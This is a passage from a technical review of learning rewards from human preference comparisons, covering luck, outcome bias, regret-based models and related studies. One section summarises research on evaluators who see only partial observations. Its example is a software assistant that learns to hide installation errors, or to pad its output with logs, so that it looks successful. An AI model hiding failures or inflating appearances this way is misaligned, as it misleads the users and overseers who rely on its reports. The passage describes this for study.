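Multiplying every reward by the same positive number is one such change. Another is potential shaping, which the first section described without discounting. If Φ is the number assigned to each state, and is zero where the run has ended, the full formula is

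new reward = old reward + γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that shrinks later rewards. Points for getting closer to the office are harmless if they follow this formula, because the agent loses them when it drives away again and so gains nothing by going in circles.

The scale of the rewards doesn't affect what the agent does only if the agent looks solely for the best policy. Skalse and colleagues also study policies that give every action some probability but favour the better ones, and these change with the scale. Scale also matters for language models. The formula behind DPO divides the reward by β, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving the penalty for drifting from the reference model.

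The rewards for an action's possible results can also change without affecting the agent's choice, as long as their average stays the same. In the commuter example, the rewards are 10 for a clear motorway, 5 for the back road and 0 for a jam. The motorway is jammed one day in four, so its average reward is 7.5. If the reward for a clear motorway drops to 8 and the reward for a jam rises to 6, the average is still 7.5 and the agent still takes the motorway. But the jam now has a higher reward than the back road, even though the person ranked it lower. A reward therefore doesn't have to match all of someone's comparisons to produce the right behaviour, and matching them all doesn't guarantee it.

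The agent behaves the same under both sets of rewards only while the traffic doesn't change. If jams become three times as common, the original rewards give the motorway an average of 2.5 and the agent switches to the back road. The altered rewards give the motorway 6.5, so the agent stays on it. Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. When a reward is altered in this way for one environment and used in another, it can have any average in the new environment for any action whose outcome probabilities differ between the two.

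They also work out how much of a reward function different kinds of data leave undetermined, assuming unlimited data and a person who judges by total reward. "Noisy" in the table means Bradley–Terry noise of known strength.

| Data from the person | What remains undetermined | Does it settle the best policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of segments | Rewards for impossible steps | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of complete runs | Potential shaping; rewards for steps the agent can never reach | Yes |
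| Choices between lotteries over complete runs | The same, and the overall scale | Yes |
| Noiseless comparisons of complete runs | At least the same as for lotteries | Not always |
| Noiseless comparisons of segments | Rewards for impossible steps; the scale, and in some environments the sizes of the gaps | Not always |

(The shaping in the table has to give every starting state the same number, or it would alter comparisons between runs that start in different places.)

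Skalse and colleagues conclude that most kinds of data, except noiseless comparisons, are enough to find the best policy if the agent acts in the environment where it learned the reward. They warn that comparisons with many kinds of noise other than Bradley–Terry's would not reveal the sizes of the gaps in reward either.

Even noiseless comparisons can reveal something about the sizes of rewards if the person actually adds them up. Someone who would rather make two wrong turns than sit in one jam has implied that a jam is more than twice as bad as a wrong turn. In some environments, enough such comparisons determine all the rewards up to scale, while in others they determine only the order of the step rewards and which of them are positive, zero or negative.

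### Is every numerical reward for an ordinal problem biased?

Joppen and Fürnkranz write that when outcomes have only a ranking, "a numerical reward signal is necessarily biased". Joppen, Wirth and Fürnkranz (2018) had already suggested, in *Preference-Based Monte Carlo Tree Search*, that turning numbers into comparisons may remove bias instead of losing information. They tested two search algorithms on the 8-puzzle, a sliding-tile game. One received numerical estimates of the distance to the solution, and the other learned only which of two positions had the better estimate. At their best settings, the two solved the puzzle about equally often. But each move in the 8-puzzle always has the same result, so the sizes of the gaps between the numbers should matter least here.

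Bias in the statistical sense is a systematic error. For example, someone who rates films out of ten may become more generous as the day goes on, so that her ratings misstate her real opinions. Asking her to compare films instead may well reduce this error. But an error is a departure from a true value. If a problem is truly ordinal, there is no true ratio between the gaps separating the ranked options, so no reward can misstate that ratio.

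Drago and colleagues use the word differently, to mean that a reward has to fix the sizes of the gaps. The claim is true in this sense and easy to prove. Any three numbers that rank healthy above unchanged and unchanged above dead produce some finite d, and the agent then gives every treatment whose odds of a cure exceed d.

An agent without the numbers still faces the trade-off, because it must either give the 90% treatment or withhold it. Joppen and Fürnkranz's purely ordinal algorithm picks the option that more often gives the better result, and they acknowledge that it would accept a treatment that kills 49% of patients. When the only alternative is to do nothing, an agent with d = 1 makes the same choices as the ordinal algorithm. In the trial with four options, about 84 of 500 patients died under the ordinal algorithm at the setting that produced the most wellbeing, slightly more than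 under the numerical algorithm.

Another of Joppen and Fürnkranz's algorithms compares deaths first and wellbeing second, and at its best setting only two or three patients died per run. But putting deaths first is a preference between lotteries, which the ranking of outcomes does not include. It is also a strict preference, since it would rule out a treatment that cured 999 patients in 1,000 and killed one. Joppen and Fürnkranz argue that no numerical score can express this aim, which is true if the agent could face any possible treatment. For the four options in their trial, however, any reward for death below −0.5 would have made the mild treatment the best choice.

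Whether a trade-off is objectionable depends on whose it is. Suppose a patient considers some gambles and finds that she would accept the treatment at a 96% chance of a cure, refuse it at 94%, and be indifferent at 95%. Then d = 19 is her own trade-off, and it would be odd to call a reward of 1, 0 and −19 biased just because her ranking of the outcomes did not determine it. Another patient might accept at 99%, refuse at 80%, and have no settled view in between. Her answers are consistent with any d between 4 and 99, but the equal-gaps fit has d = 1, so an agent using it would give her the treatment at an 80% chance of a cure, which she has refused.

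## Why can a preference reverse when an outcome turns out to be luck?

The patient who refused the treatment at an 80% chance of a cure knew the odds when she answered, but people who compare recordings of an agent usually don't. They see one outcome and may change their preference when they learn how likely it was.

### A shortcut that works one time in five

Suppose a navigation agent can send a driver home by two routes. The safe route always takes 30 minutes, which is worth 6 to her. The shortcut takes 10 minutes one time in five, which is worth 10. The other four times the car gets stuck, which is worth 0. The driver watches one recording of each route, and she prefers the shortcut because the road happens to be clear in its recording. After she learns the odds, she prefers the safe route.

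This example is constructed, but the problem it illustrates is known. Knox and colleagues observed in 2022 that the usual preference model can favour "suboptimal actions with lucky outcomes, like buying a lottery ticket".

The driver's two answers are consistent if she was comparing two completed journeys in the first and two routes in the second. The shortcut journey had a return of 10, which is more than 6, but the shortcut's expected return is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0 = 2, which is less than 6. The same reward function gives both answers. But a dataset stores both kinds of comparison the same way, as a pair of recordings with the preferred one marked, so the algorithm has to assume which kind she was making.

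### Partial return, regret and change in expected return

That assumption is part of the preference model. Three common models each give a segment a score and then put the gap between two scores into the Bradley–Terry formula. Two of the scores need some notation. V\*(s) is the value of a state, meaning the expected return from that state onwards if the agent acts as well as possible. Q\*(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. The scores are:

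partial return = Σ r

regret = Σ (V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a))

change in expected return = Σ r + V\*(last state) − V\*(first state)

Each sum runs over the steps of the segment, and r is the reward for a step. A high partial return or change in expected return counts in a segment's favour, while a high regret counts against it.

At the start, the driver's Q\* is 6 for the safe route and 2 for the shortcut. The safe route is the best action, so V\* is 6. At the end of a journey, V\* is 0 because there is nothing more to gain. These values give the following scores.

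| | Safe run | Quick shortcut | Stuck shortcut | Chance of preferring the quick shortcut to the safe run | Chance of preferring the stuck shortcut to the safe run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | 6 | 10 | 0 | 98% | 0.2% |
| Regret | 0 | 4 | 4 | 2% | 2% |
| Change in expected return | 0 | 4 | −6 | 98% | 0.2% |

Partial return and change in expected return agree here because the recordings show complete journeys from the same starting point. They differ when a recording stops early. If both recordings end before the driver gets home, but after the shortcut has turned out to be clear, neither segment has earned any reward yet, so partial return gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. The change in expected return is still 10 − 6 = 4 for the shortcut and 6 − 6 = 0 for the safe route, so the shortcut still has a 98% chance. Knox and colleagues give a starker case, in which one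 car is speeding towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet, and another has just escaped a crash with a scrape. The first has the higher partial return because only the scrape has reduced the reward so far.

The difference between regret and change in expected return is exactly the effect of luck. At each step, define luck as the reward received plus the value of the new state, minus the Q\* of the action taken. Then

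change in expected return = luck − regret

The quick shortcut has luck of 10 − 2 = 8 and regret of 4, so luck minus regret is 4. The stuck shortcut has luck of 0 − 2 = −2 and the same regret, so the result is −6. Over many trips, luck averages zero, since 0.2 × 8 − 0.8 × 2 = 0. Where nothing happens by chance, luck is always zero, and regret is the change in expected return with its sign reversed.

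*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) treats change in expected return and regret as separate preference models because luck can make them disagree. In its delivery game, a vehicle that enters a tunnel comes out at a random exit. One exit has a sheep on it, and a vehicle that hits the sheep loses 50 points and ends its run. If a vehicle enters the tunnel unwisely but comes out beside its goal, it scores well on change in expected return and badly on regret.

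### What each kind of answer reveals

Knox and colleagues use a small gamble to show why the choice of model matters. An agent can take a safe action worth 0 or a risky one that is equally likely to win some amount or lose 10. The risky action is better if the win is worth 11, and the safe action is better if the win is worth 9. As with the medical treatment, the ranking of the outcomes is the same in both cases, so the preferences of a person who judges by partial return and never makes a mistake can't show the learner which action to take.

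When the win is worth 11, a person who judges by regret prefers both runs of the risky action, including the one that lost, to the safe run. When the win is worth 9, she prefers the safe run to both risky runs. Knox and colleagues point out that she is in effect comparing lotteries, as von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires.

Knox and colleagues also prove that comparisons based on regret always contain enough information to recover the best policies. A segment has zero regret exactly when every decision in it was the best available, so the learner can identify the best actions from the segments that no other segment beats. The proof does not depend on noise in the answers, unlike the recovery of gaps from Bradley–Terry win rates. It does assume that the person can recognise the best decision, which they accept is less likely where she has little expertise.

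Judging by regret also leaves out information. Someone who judges purely by regret is indifferent between the quick shortcut and the stuck one, because the decision was the same in both, so her answers don't reveal that she would rather be home than stuck. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues make the same point about lotteries, where a learner can infer from partial return that winning beats losing, and from regret that buying the ticket was a mistake. They suggest deliberately collecting both kinds of answer. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can give either kind, depending on their training and on how the interface presents the question. Experiments with human subjects have since tested this.

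### How a learner can misread the driver

After the driver's first answer, the learner may credit the decision to take the shortcut instead of the quick arrival. Each journey has two steps, choosing the road and arriving. If the algorithm splits the credit as it did with the bridge, choosing the shortcut and arriving in 10 minutes each get a reward equal to a quarter of the gap between the journeys, and each step of the safe journey gets minus a quarter of the gap. Neither recording includes being stuck, so its reward stays at zero.

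Now suppose the agent knows the true odds. It values the shortcut at 1/4 + 0.2 × 1/4 = 0.3 of the gap and the safe route at −0.5, so it takes the shortcut every day and gets stuck four days in five. Knowing the odds doesn't help because the agent collects part of the reward as soon as it turns into the shortcut.

One more comparison corrects this, as it did for the bridge. If the driver also sees a shortcut run that gets stuck and prefers the safe run to it, the reward for choosing the shortcut and both rewards on the safe journey become zero. The quick arrival gets a positive reward, and being stuck gets an equal negative one. The shortcut is then worth 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 in units of the quick-arrival reward, so the agent takes the safe route.

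The driver's second answer can mislead the learner about what she wants. She now prefers the safe route, but the recordings attached to her answer still show a 30-minute journey and a 10-minute one. A learner that assumes partial return infers that she prefers to arrive late. The agent behaves well for now, because this mistaken reward also favours the safe route. But if the council widens the shortcut so that it is always clear, the agent will keep taking the 30-minute route.

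*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens when people judge by regret but the algorithm assumes they judge by partial return. Advantage is regret with its sign reversed. In the driver's case, the algorithm would fit 0 for the safe run and −4 for the shortcut. These numbers are correct as advantages, because the shortcut scores 4 points less on average than the safe route, but they are wrong as rewards for arriving. After the road is widened, the shortcut has an advantage of 0 and the safe route −4, but the fitted rewards don't change.

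A learner that keeps both of the driver's answers may average them. The driver preferred the shortcut in one answer and rejected it in the other, so arriving in 10 minutes and arriving in 30 get the same reward. If being stuck has a lower reward, the agent will refuse the shortcut even when it is clear 99 times in 100. Yet by the driver's own numbers, the shortcut is the better choice whenever its chance of being clear is above 60%.

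Pooling many people's answers turns a split between them into a reward gap, and here people can disagree even if they all share the driver's preferences. The shortcut gets the higher reward unless most of them have learned how often it works, in which case the safe route does. Whether a person knew the odds is hidden context, meaning something that affected her comparison but that the reward model doesn't receive. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) studies a similar mixture in data for language models, where some raters were told to prefer helpful and honest answers and others to prefer answers that refuse harmful requests. A single reward model trained on both sets has no input showing which instructions a rater followed.

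### When luck needs no special treatment

The learner avoids all of these errors if it assigns rewards to outcomes and uses the right odds. Training an agent to maximise expected return already averages over lucky and unlucky results, so the agent can value a quick arrival highly and still avoid a road that rarely leads to one. If the reward is 10 for a clear shortcut, 6 for the safe route and 0 for a blocked shortcut, the agent takes the safe route when the shortcut is clear one time in five, and switches if that chance rises above three in five.

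The gaps between rewards have to be right too. If the quick arrival stays at 10 and being stuck at 0, the learner can infer from comparisons of single journeys only that v, the reward for the 30-minute journey, is between 0 and 10. Setting v to 1 would match the driver's ranking of all three journeys, but the agent would wrongly take the shortcut, because its expected reward is 2. With equal gaps, v is 5 and the agent chooses correctly at the present odds. It would then choose wrongly only if the shortcut's chance of being clear were between 50% and 60%.

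So a fitted reward predicts the driver's reversal whenever v is above 2. Her second answer also helps the learner fit v. If the learner records it as a comparison between a certain 30-minute journey and a one-in-five gamble, it can rule out every v below 2. Recording the answer as another comparison between the same two journeys loses this information and adds a false statement about arrival times.

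Longer recordings can have a similar effect without stating the odds. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* argues that a very long trajectory works like a lottery, because the share of time it spends in each state acts as a probability. A recording of 100 trips by the shortcut would typically show about 20 quick arrivals and 80 failures, with a total return near 200, while 100 trips by the safe route would total 600. Few people would watch recordings that long, but a driver who did would nearly be comparing the routes themselves, and luck would have little influence on her answer.

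### Was the driver judging decisions all along?

How a learner should treat the driver's first answer depends on why she gave it. She may have been choosing a route both times, using the recording as evidence of what the shortcut is like, rather than comparing two particular journeys.

If so, her first answer may have been reasonable. Suppose that before watching anything, she considers every success rate for the shortcut, from 0 to 100%, equally likely. She expects it to work half the time, so she values it at 5 and prefers the safe route. After she sees one clear run, Bayes' rule raises her estimate to two thirds. The shortcut is now worth 6.7 to her, and she prefers it. When she learns that the true rate is one in five, its value drops to 2 and she prefers the safe route again.

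The regret model gave her first answer a probability of 2% because it assumed she knew the true odds. With her own estimate of two thirds, the shortcut has zero regret and the safe route has a regret of about 0.7, so the model gives the shortcut a 66% chance of being preferred. A person can judge decisions consistently and still favour a lucky run if that run is most of what she knows about the odds.

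### Did she learn something new?

On that account the driver's goals stayed the same and her beliefs changed. The account also works for someone who judges partly by results and partly by what she expects to happen next. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* proposes a preference model for this person, based on a score called the bootstrapped return:

bootstrapped return = Σ r + V(last state)

It resembles the change in expected return, but V is the person's own estimate of what will follow, which may be wrong. The learner fits r and V together so that r can capture her goals and V her beliefs.

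The paper illustrates this with a robot on a grid looking for treasure. One person knows that the left edge is a dead end. Another wrongly believes that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, near the treasure, so she prefers a trajectory that goes left. Suppose the learner uses the true layout and is designed as if she knew it too. With a regret-based model, it infers a large reward at the left edge to explain her choice. With the bootstrapped model, it can instead infer a high V there.

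In a simulation, two artificial people wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a 5 × 5 grid, but one of them believed the robot could pass through the outer walls. The learner recovered the same reward function from both. With rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, the typical error fell to 0.1 after roughly 15,000 comparisons of three-state trajectories. Learning was faster when the compared trajectories ended in the same state, because V is then the same for both and cancels. The artificial people chose exactly as the model assumes, so the simulation tests the fitting procedure, not whether real people choose this way.

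The next table gives the paper's results for unlimited data. Each entry shows whether the learner is sure to recover a reward that matches the person's preferences. The paper uses advantage, so "regret" here means negated regret.

| What the person's choices follow | Learner assumes partial return | Learner assumes regret | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
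| Regret, with correct beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Regret, with false beliefs | No | No | No |
| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

(In the second row, the learner also has to know the correct odds.)

The bootstrapped model would help in the driver's case if her recordings stopped at the turn into the shortcut. V at that point would be high before she learned the odds and 2 afterwards, while the rewards for arriving stayed the same. The learner would need a separate V for each state of knowledge, because a single V fitted to both answers would average them.

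The bootstrapped return allows for false beliefs about what happens after a recording ends, but not about what else could have happened during it. With complete journeys, nothing follows the last state, so V can't absorb the driver's beliefs about the road. If she was judging decisions with a mistaken idea of the odds, her case belongs in the third row, where none of the three models is sure to work.

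*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) takes a more general approach and infers a person's preferences, false beliefs and biases together from a sequence of her actions. It warns that an algorithm which treats systematic errors as random noise may infer that a person doesn't want an option when a bias stops her from choosing it. The algorithm may still predict her behaviour well. In tests on simple grid worlds, the method made the same kinds of inference as human judges, explaining odd choices by false beliefs or strong temptations.

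### Or was the first answer outcome bias?

Outcome bias is the tendency to rate a decision as better because it turned out well, even when the rater knows everything the decision-maker knew. In five experiments reported in 1988, Jonathan Baron and John Hershey gave students descriptions of medical decisions and monetary gambles, along with how each had turned out. In one case, a physician goes ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. Students rated the same decision more highly when the operation succeeded than when the patient died. The students who were asked agreed that outcomes should not affect such ratings, but their own ratings showed the effect. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the first experiment in 2023 with several hundred people recruited online and found the bias again.

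The driver's first answer doesn't fit this definition of outcome bias, because she didn't know the odds when she gave it. Baron and Hershey's students did know them, and the outcome still affected their ratings. A strongly biased driver would still favour the shortcut after learning that it fails four times in five, because it worked in the recording. This driver changes her answer fully, which is some evidence that she was missing a fact. She could still have been somewhat biased, for example if she took one clear run as near-proof that the shortcut always works.

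More ratings from the driver would make the explanations easier to separate. Suppose she learns the odds first and then rates the decision to take the shortcut twice, once after a quick trip and once after getting stuck. If she judges the decision and has no outcome bias, the two ratings will be the same. If they differ, she is either biased or rating the trips instead of the decision, and we can't tell which from the ratings alone.

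*Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information* gives an example in which a person bids for a bar of chocolate just after the announcer has mentioned a random number, and the bid drifts towards that number. This looks like anchoring, a well-known bias. The paper then describes a second person who enjoys naming prices close to numbers she has recently heard, and who values that enjoyment at exactly the amount by which the first person's bid drifts. Both make the same bids, so an observer cannot tell from the bids whether the drift is an error to correct or a preference to respect.

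In the driver's case as described, new information is the simplest explanation. It accounts for both answers without assuming that she made a mistake or changed her goals. The idea that she was judging decisions all along also depends on her having learned something new. Outcome bias is still a reason for caution, because a lucky result may keep influencing a person after she learns the odds.

### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

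The driver saw the whole of each journey but didn't know what else might have happened. Many evaluators also miss part of what did happen. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model such an evaluator as someone who forms a belief about the full run from whatever she observes. She values an observation at the average return of the runs that might lie behind it:

judged value = Σ (probability she gives to a run, having seen the observation) × (return of that run)

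Her comparisons then follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with judged values in place of true returns. A standard algorithm assumes that she saw everything, so it treats the judged value of a run as its actual return.

Suppose the driver's recording of the shortcut stops at the turn, and she believes there is a 70% chance the car got through. She values the recording at 0.7 × 10 = 7, whether the car got home or is still stuck. She therefore values a policy of always taking the shortcut at 7 and the safe route at 6, although the shortcut policy's true average is 2. Training on her comparisons produces an agent that takes the shortcut.

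Lang and colleagues separate overestimation from underestimation in such judgements. The driver overestimates each stuck run by 7 and underestimates each quick one by 3. Weighted by the true odds, these errors average 5.6 points of overestimation and 0.6 of underestimation, so the shortcut looks 5 points better than it is. They prove that when training on partial observations leads to a policy that isn't truly the best, the policy shows at least one of two faults. In deceptive inflation, the policy looks better than it is because the evaluator overestimates it more than the best policy. In overjustification, the policy gives up true reward to make a good impression. Their proof assumes that the same run always produces the same observation.

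The main example is a software assistant that can hide error messages while installing a program. If the user sees no error, either the assistant did nothing or it hid the error from a failed installation. A user who takes the lack of errors as a good sign rewards the assistant for hiding them. In another version, the assistant fills the screen with needlessly long logs to show that it is working.

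The errors cancel on average if the evaluator knows the agent's policy and reasons perfectly about the true odds, a case that Lang and colleagues call unrealistic. The driver would then give the car a 20% chance of getting through and would still value every recording of the shortcut at 2. She would underestimate the quick runs by 8 and overestimate the stuck ones by 2, but only a fifth of the runs are quick, so her average would be correct. Lang and colleagues note that an evaluator with this much knowledge wouldn't need to watch anything, because she could work out the policy's expected return directly.

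## Do people judge what happened or how well it was decided?

Partial return and regret often predict different answers, so experimenters can compare both predictions with the answers people actually give. Suppose a van loses a point for every step it takes before reaching its goal. One recording shows it moving two steps towards the goal, and another shows two steps away. The van loses 2 points in each, so partial return predicts that people will pick either recording equally often. But the second recording has a regret of 4, because the van has wasted two steps and needs two more to get back, so regret predicts that people will prefer the first. In their 2022 paper, Knox and colleagues asked people to judge recordings like these.

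### The delivery task

The experimenters recruited 143 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and taught them a game on a 10 × 10 grid. The player drives a delivery van one square at a time. Reaching the destination earns $50 and hitting a sheep costs $50, and either one ends the run. A step costs $1 on ordinary road and $2 on brick. Some squares also hold a coin worth $1 or a roadblock that costs $1. The instructions told players to make as much money as possible, so the experimenters knew which reward function the answers should reflect. They designed the game so that people could easily spot bad driving but would find it hard to work out the best route.

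Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-step segments and answered "left", "right", "same" or "can't tell". Knox and colleagues discarded the "can't tell" answers. They also dropped 58 people who did badly on a test of the rules, and 35 more who had at least once preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding it. That left 50 people and 1,812 comparisons. A collision scores very badly under both preference models, so the filter doesn't obviously favour either one, but the remaining answers are probably more careful than those of ordinary raters.

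If people judged only by partial return, the van's position at the start and end of a segment would not affect their answers. To test this, Knox and colleagues looked at pairs of segments with the same difference in partial return. In the two groups with enough data, people tended to prefer the segment that improved the van's position more, with a rank correlation of about 0.3.

They also measured how well each model predicted answers that were not used to fit it. The last column of the table converts the loss into the probability that the model typically gave to a person's actual answer.

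| Preference model | Loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.693 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.620 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.573 | 56% |
| Freely weighted mix of start value, partial return and end value | 0.548 | 58% |

Regret predicts people's answers better than partial return does, but neither predicts them well. Part of the remaining loss is unavoidable, because every "same" answer adds at least 0.69. Regret gives equal weight to the rewards received, the value of the end state and the value of the start state, which it subtracts. The best-fitting mix, in the last row, gave the end state 94% of the weight of the rewards, but the start state only 53%. People gave a van some credit for starting in a good place, which regret does not. Allowing for a share of random answers, as Christiano and colleagues did, did not improve any of the predictions.

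Knox and colleagues then hid the true rewards, fitted a reward function to the answers under each model, and scored the resulting policies. Random driving scored 0, the best possible driving scored 1, and anything above 0.9 counted as near-optimal. With about 180 comparisons or more, both models always produced near-optimal driving, though the regret model nearly always scored slightly higher. With about 18 to 90 comparisons, the regret model reached that level more often.

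Partial return did this well only because of extra data. The first round of collection produced 1,437 comparisons. Learning from these with regret led to a policy that scored 0.999, while learning with partial return led to one that scored −12.7, far worse than random driving. Knox and colleagues then collected more comparisons specifically to help partial return, and the main results use both rounds.

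None of this tests how people treat luck, because no action's result in the delivery task depends on chance. Regret and change in expected return therefore predict the same answers, so this experiment can't separate them. The answers show that people weigh more than the rewards received during a segment, but not whether they would favour a good decision that turned out badly over a bad one that turned out well. Testing that requires a task like Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' delivery game, where a tunnel with random exits can make the same decision turn out well or badly. Baron and Hershey's students let outcomes affect their ratings even when they knew the odds, which is a reason to doubt that people would judge purely by regret.

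### What unlimited comparisons can recover

Which kind of answer would be more useful to a learner is a separate question. Suppose the learner assumes the correct preference model and sees every possible pair of segments of some length, each compared infinitely often. Knox and colleagues call the model identifiable if every reward function that fits this data as well as possible has the same best policies as the person's own reward function.

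Regret always passes this test, because the segments with zero regret show which actions are best even when the answers contain no noise. This guarantee covers only the environment where the person made the comparisons.

Partial return can fail the test in several ways. One is that answers without noise reveal only the order of the segments' totals. This happened in the gamble with a win worth 9 or 11, but it can also happen in a task without chance. Suppose a driver can leave a town over one big bridge with a £10 toll, or over two small bridges in a row with equal tolls. If the small tolls are £4 each, the small bridges are cheaper, at £8 in total. If they are £6 each, the total is £12 and the big bridge is cheaper. In both cases, someone who compares single crossings prefers either small bridge to the big one and is indifferent between the small ones. Comparing longer segments would settle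 this case, but Knox and colleagues show how to build a similar one for any fixed segment length.

The right kind of noise would help here. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a small bridge would beat the big one 99.8% of the time with £4 tolls and 98.2% of the time with £6 tolls. But Knox and colleagues call relying on noise with such a specific structure "an undesirable crutch".

Noise in people's answers doesn't help the learner find the right reward when runs can have different lengths. If the learner adds the same number to the reward for every step, two three-step segments both gain three times that number. The difference between them stays the same, so the predicted answers do too, but the best policy may change. For example, adding $2 per step would turn a $1 cost into a $1 gain, and the van would avoid its destination forever to keep collecting money.

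This is why partial return did so badly in the first round of data. When Knox and colleagues removed only the pairs in which a segment ends early from the full dataset, the score was again −12.7. Those pairs matter because the learner assumes that a finished run continues in a final state where every step earns zero. A segment that ends early includes some of these steps, and since their reward is fixed, the learner can no longer add a constant to every step. Skalse and colleagues make the same assumption, which is why noisy comparisons of segments determine the best policy in their results.

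Valuing the time after a run at zero still adds information. If finishing one delivery frees the van for another paid job, that time is worth more than zero. Other methods force every run to the same length, rescale the rewards or penalise large rewards. Knox and colleagues object that papers using these methods don't discuss what the choice implies about the person's aims.

Partial return also fails when segments have only one step. The partial return of one step is its immediate reward, which doesn't depend on the discount factor, so we can't tell from comparisons of single steps whether a person would take £6 now or wait one step for £10. With a discount factor of 0.5, the later payment is worth £5 and she should take the £6, but with 0.9 it is worth £9 and she should wait. This matters for language models because developers usually collect comparisons of single replies and treat each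 reply as one step. Regret avoids the problem because an action's regret includes its discounted future consequences.

Knox and colleagues also ran a simulation in which outcomes depended on chance. On small grids, one square gave a safe 50 points, while risky squares gave a win or a loss with equal probability. Simulated people compared 3,000 pairs of segments in each grid, and the researchers tested ten grids for each combination of win and loss sizes. The regret learner was near-optimal in every grid. When the win was 1,000 and the loss was 50, the partial-return learner failed in all ten grids, with or without noise in the answers. When the win was 100 and the loss was 1,000, it failed in all ten without noise but succeeded in all ten with noise. It always succeeded for two other combinations. In each test the simulated people judged exactly as the learner assumed, so the results show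 how useful each kind of answer is but don't measure how often real people give it.

### When a learner treats advantages as rewards

Regret is harder to use than partial return because the learner has to find or approximate the best policy for each reward function it considers. Most systems assume partial return. If people actually judge by regret, such a system trains the agent on advantages as if they were rewards, the same mistake that kept the car on the slow road after the council widened the shortcut. Knox and colleagues (2023) examine how much harm this does.

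Using exact advantages as rewards does no harm as long as the environment stays the same. In every state, the best actions have an advantage of 0 and all others have a negative advantage, so an agent can collect at most a total of 0, and only by always choosing a best action. Using advantages this way amounts to potential shaping in which the number assigned to each state is its value. Training can also be faster, because a bad action lowers the score immediately instead of many steps later. In simulations on 100 grids, a standard algorithm learned faster from fitted advantages than from the true rewards.

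Fitted advantages are not exact, though, and comparing segments of equal length can't reveal whether a constant has been added to every advantage, just as it can't for rewards. Suppose the van circles a block of four ordinary road squares. The true advantages for one lap add up to −4, because each square costs $1 and the van ends where it began. If every fitted number is 1.5 too high, a lap scores 4 × (−1 + 1.5) = 2, so an agent that treats these numbers as rewards will circle forever without delivering anything.

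If the numbers are too low, the agent loses points on every lap and tries to end the run. That suits a delivery, but not a task that should continue indefinitely, such as patrolling a building. An agent that picks the action with the highest fitted advantage avoids both problems, because the constant shifts every action's advantage by the same amount.

Knox and colleagues compared these two ways of using the fitted numbers in 1,080 runs on grids of at most ten squares. The agents' performance differed in only 75 runs. In 73 of these, the researchers could predict which agent would do better from the sign of the best loop's total and whether the true task should end. In the other two, both agents were near-optimal.

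Including segments that continue past the end of a run at zero reward also helps here, by moving the highest fitted number in each state closer to 0, but not all the way. In the published version of the paper, Knox and colleagues describe performance with this change as "worse but not catastrophically so". They also tried shifting the numbers by hand so that the best action in each state scored exactly 0, and the difference between the two agents disappeared. They advise against this in practice, because the shift could change which policy is best if people judged by partial return after all.

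These results may explain why systems that assume partial return often work well even though partial return predicts people's answers less accurately. They also suggest another way to interpret the scores used to fine-tune language models. Developers often train a model to maximise the score of each reply separately, even though a conversation has many turns. This ignores everything that happens after the reply if the score is a reward, but it is correct if the score is an advantage, because an advantage already includes the reply's effect on the rest of the conversation.

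But all the preferences in this paper come from simulated people who judge by regret, so it has no evidence that human raters judge replies this way. Knox and colleagues also warn against concluding that partial return is safe to assume. They write that even with the longer segments, the fitted rewards often push an agent towards or away from ending a run, and that they have not worked out what determines whether the best loop's total is positive or negative.

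### What people believe about the agent

The regret model also assumes that a person imagines the agent acting as well as possible after the segment ends. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the person instead imagines how this particular agent is likely to behave. Its example is a car that can take a short road along a cliff edge or a longer one inland. The cliff road is better if the car drives perfectly, but the car should go inland if it sometimes swerves. In this model, each action's advantage depends on the policy that the person expects the agent to follow.

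To test whether such beliefs affect answers, they recruited 259 people online to compare videos of a simulated self-driving car. One group first watched the car obey traffic laws and safely overtake a slower vehicle, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no introductory video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. In each pair, the car drove the same route for the same length of time, once quickly and once more cautiously. For example, it overtook a slow car in one clip and stayed behind it in the other. All the driving was legal and nothing went wrong, so any danger was in what might happen if the car drove that way again.

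After attention checks, 146 people remained, and Dandekar and colleagues analysed 46 from each group. They averaged only the answers each person gave with extremely high confidence. People who had seen the crash leaned more towards cautious driving than people who had seen the safe video (p = 0.015). If we pick one person at random from each of these two groups, the one who saw the crash is 31 percentage points more likely to lean further towards caution than the other is. Dandekar and colleagues call this a small effect. The group with no introductory video did not differ significantly from either of the others.

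The experiment is further evidence that people judge more than what a recording shows. It is less clear that their beliefs about the car caused the difference. People who saw the crash did describe the car's abilities less favourably, according to ratings of their comments by the language model GPT-4. But watching a crash might also make people care more about safety, whichever car they are judging. Experimenters could separate these explanations by showing some participants a crash by a different car. The study also doesn't test luck, because no clip shows a risky decision turning out badly.

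If people's beliefs about the agent affect their answers, those beliefs are hidden context for the reward model. The same two clips may get different answers depending on what the person judging them has seen the agent do before, and those answers may become outdated as the agent improves.

Dandekar and colleagues also argue that a person should judge by the best policy the agent can reach through this training, which may be far from perfect. They prove that if a wrong belief makes her misjudge the value of one action by δ, the agent's expected return falls by at most δ/(1 − γ). The proof assumes that segments have one step, answers contain no noise and the agent follows every preference. With γ = 0.9, an error of 1 point can lower the return by up to 10 points, because the agent may repeat the mistake at every step. For several errors, they put the largest one into the same formula. The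 resulting limit is too low, because a person who overrates one action by 1 point and underrates a better one by 1 point may prefer an action that is almost 2 points worse.

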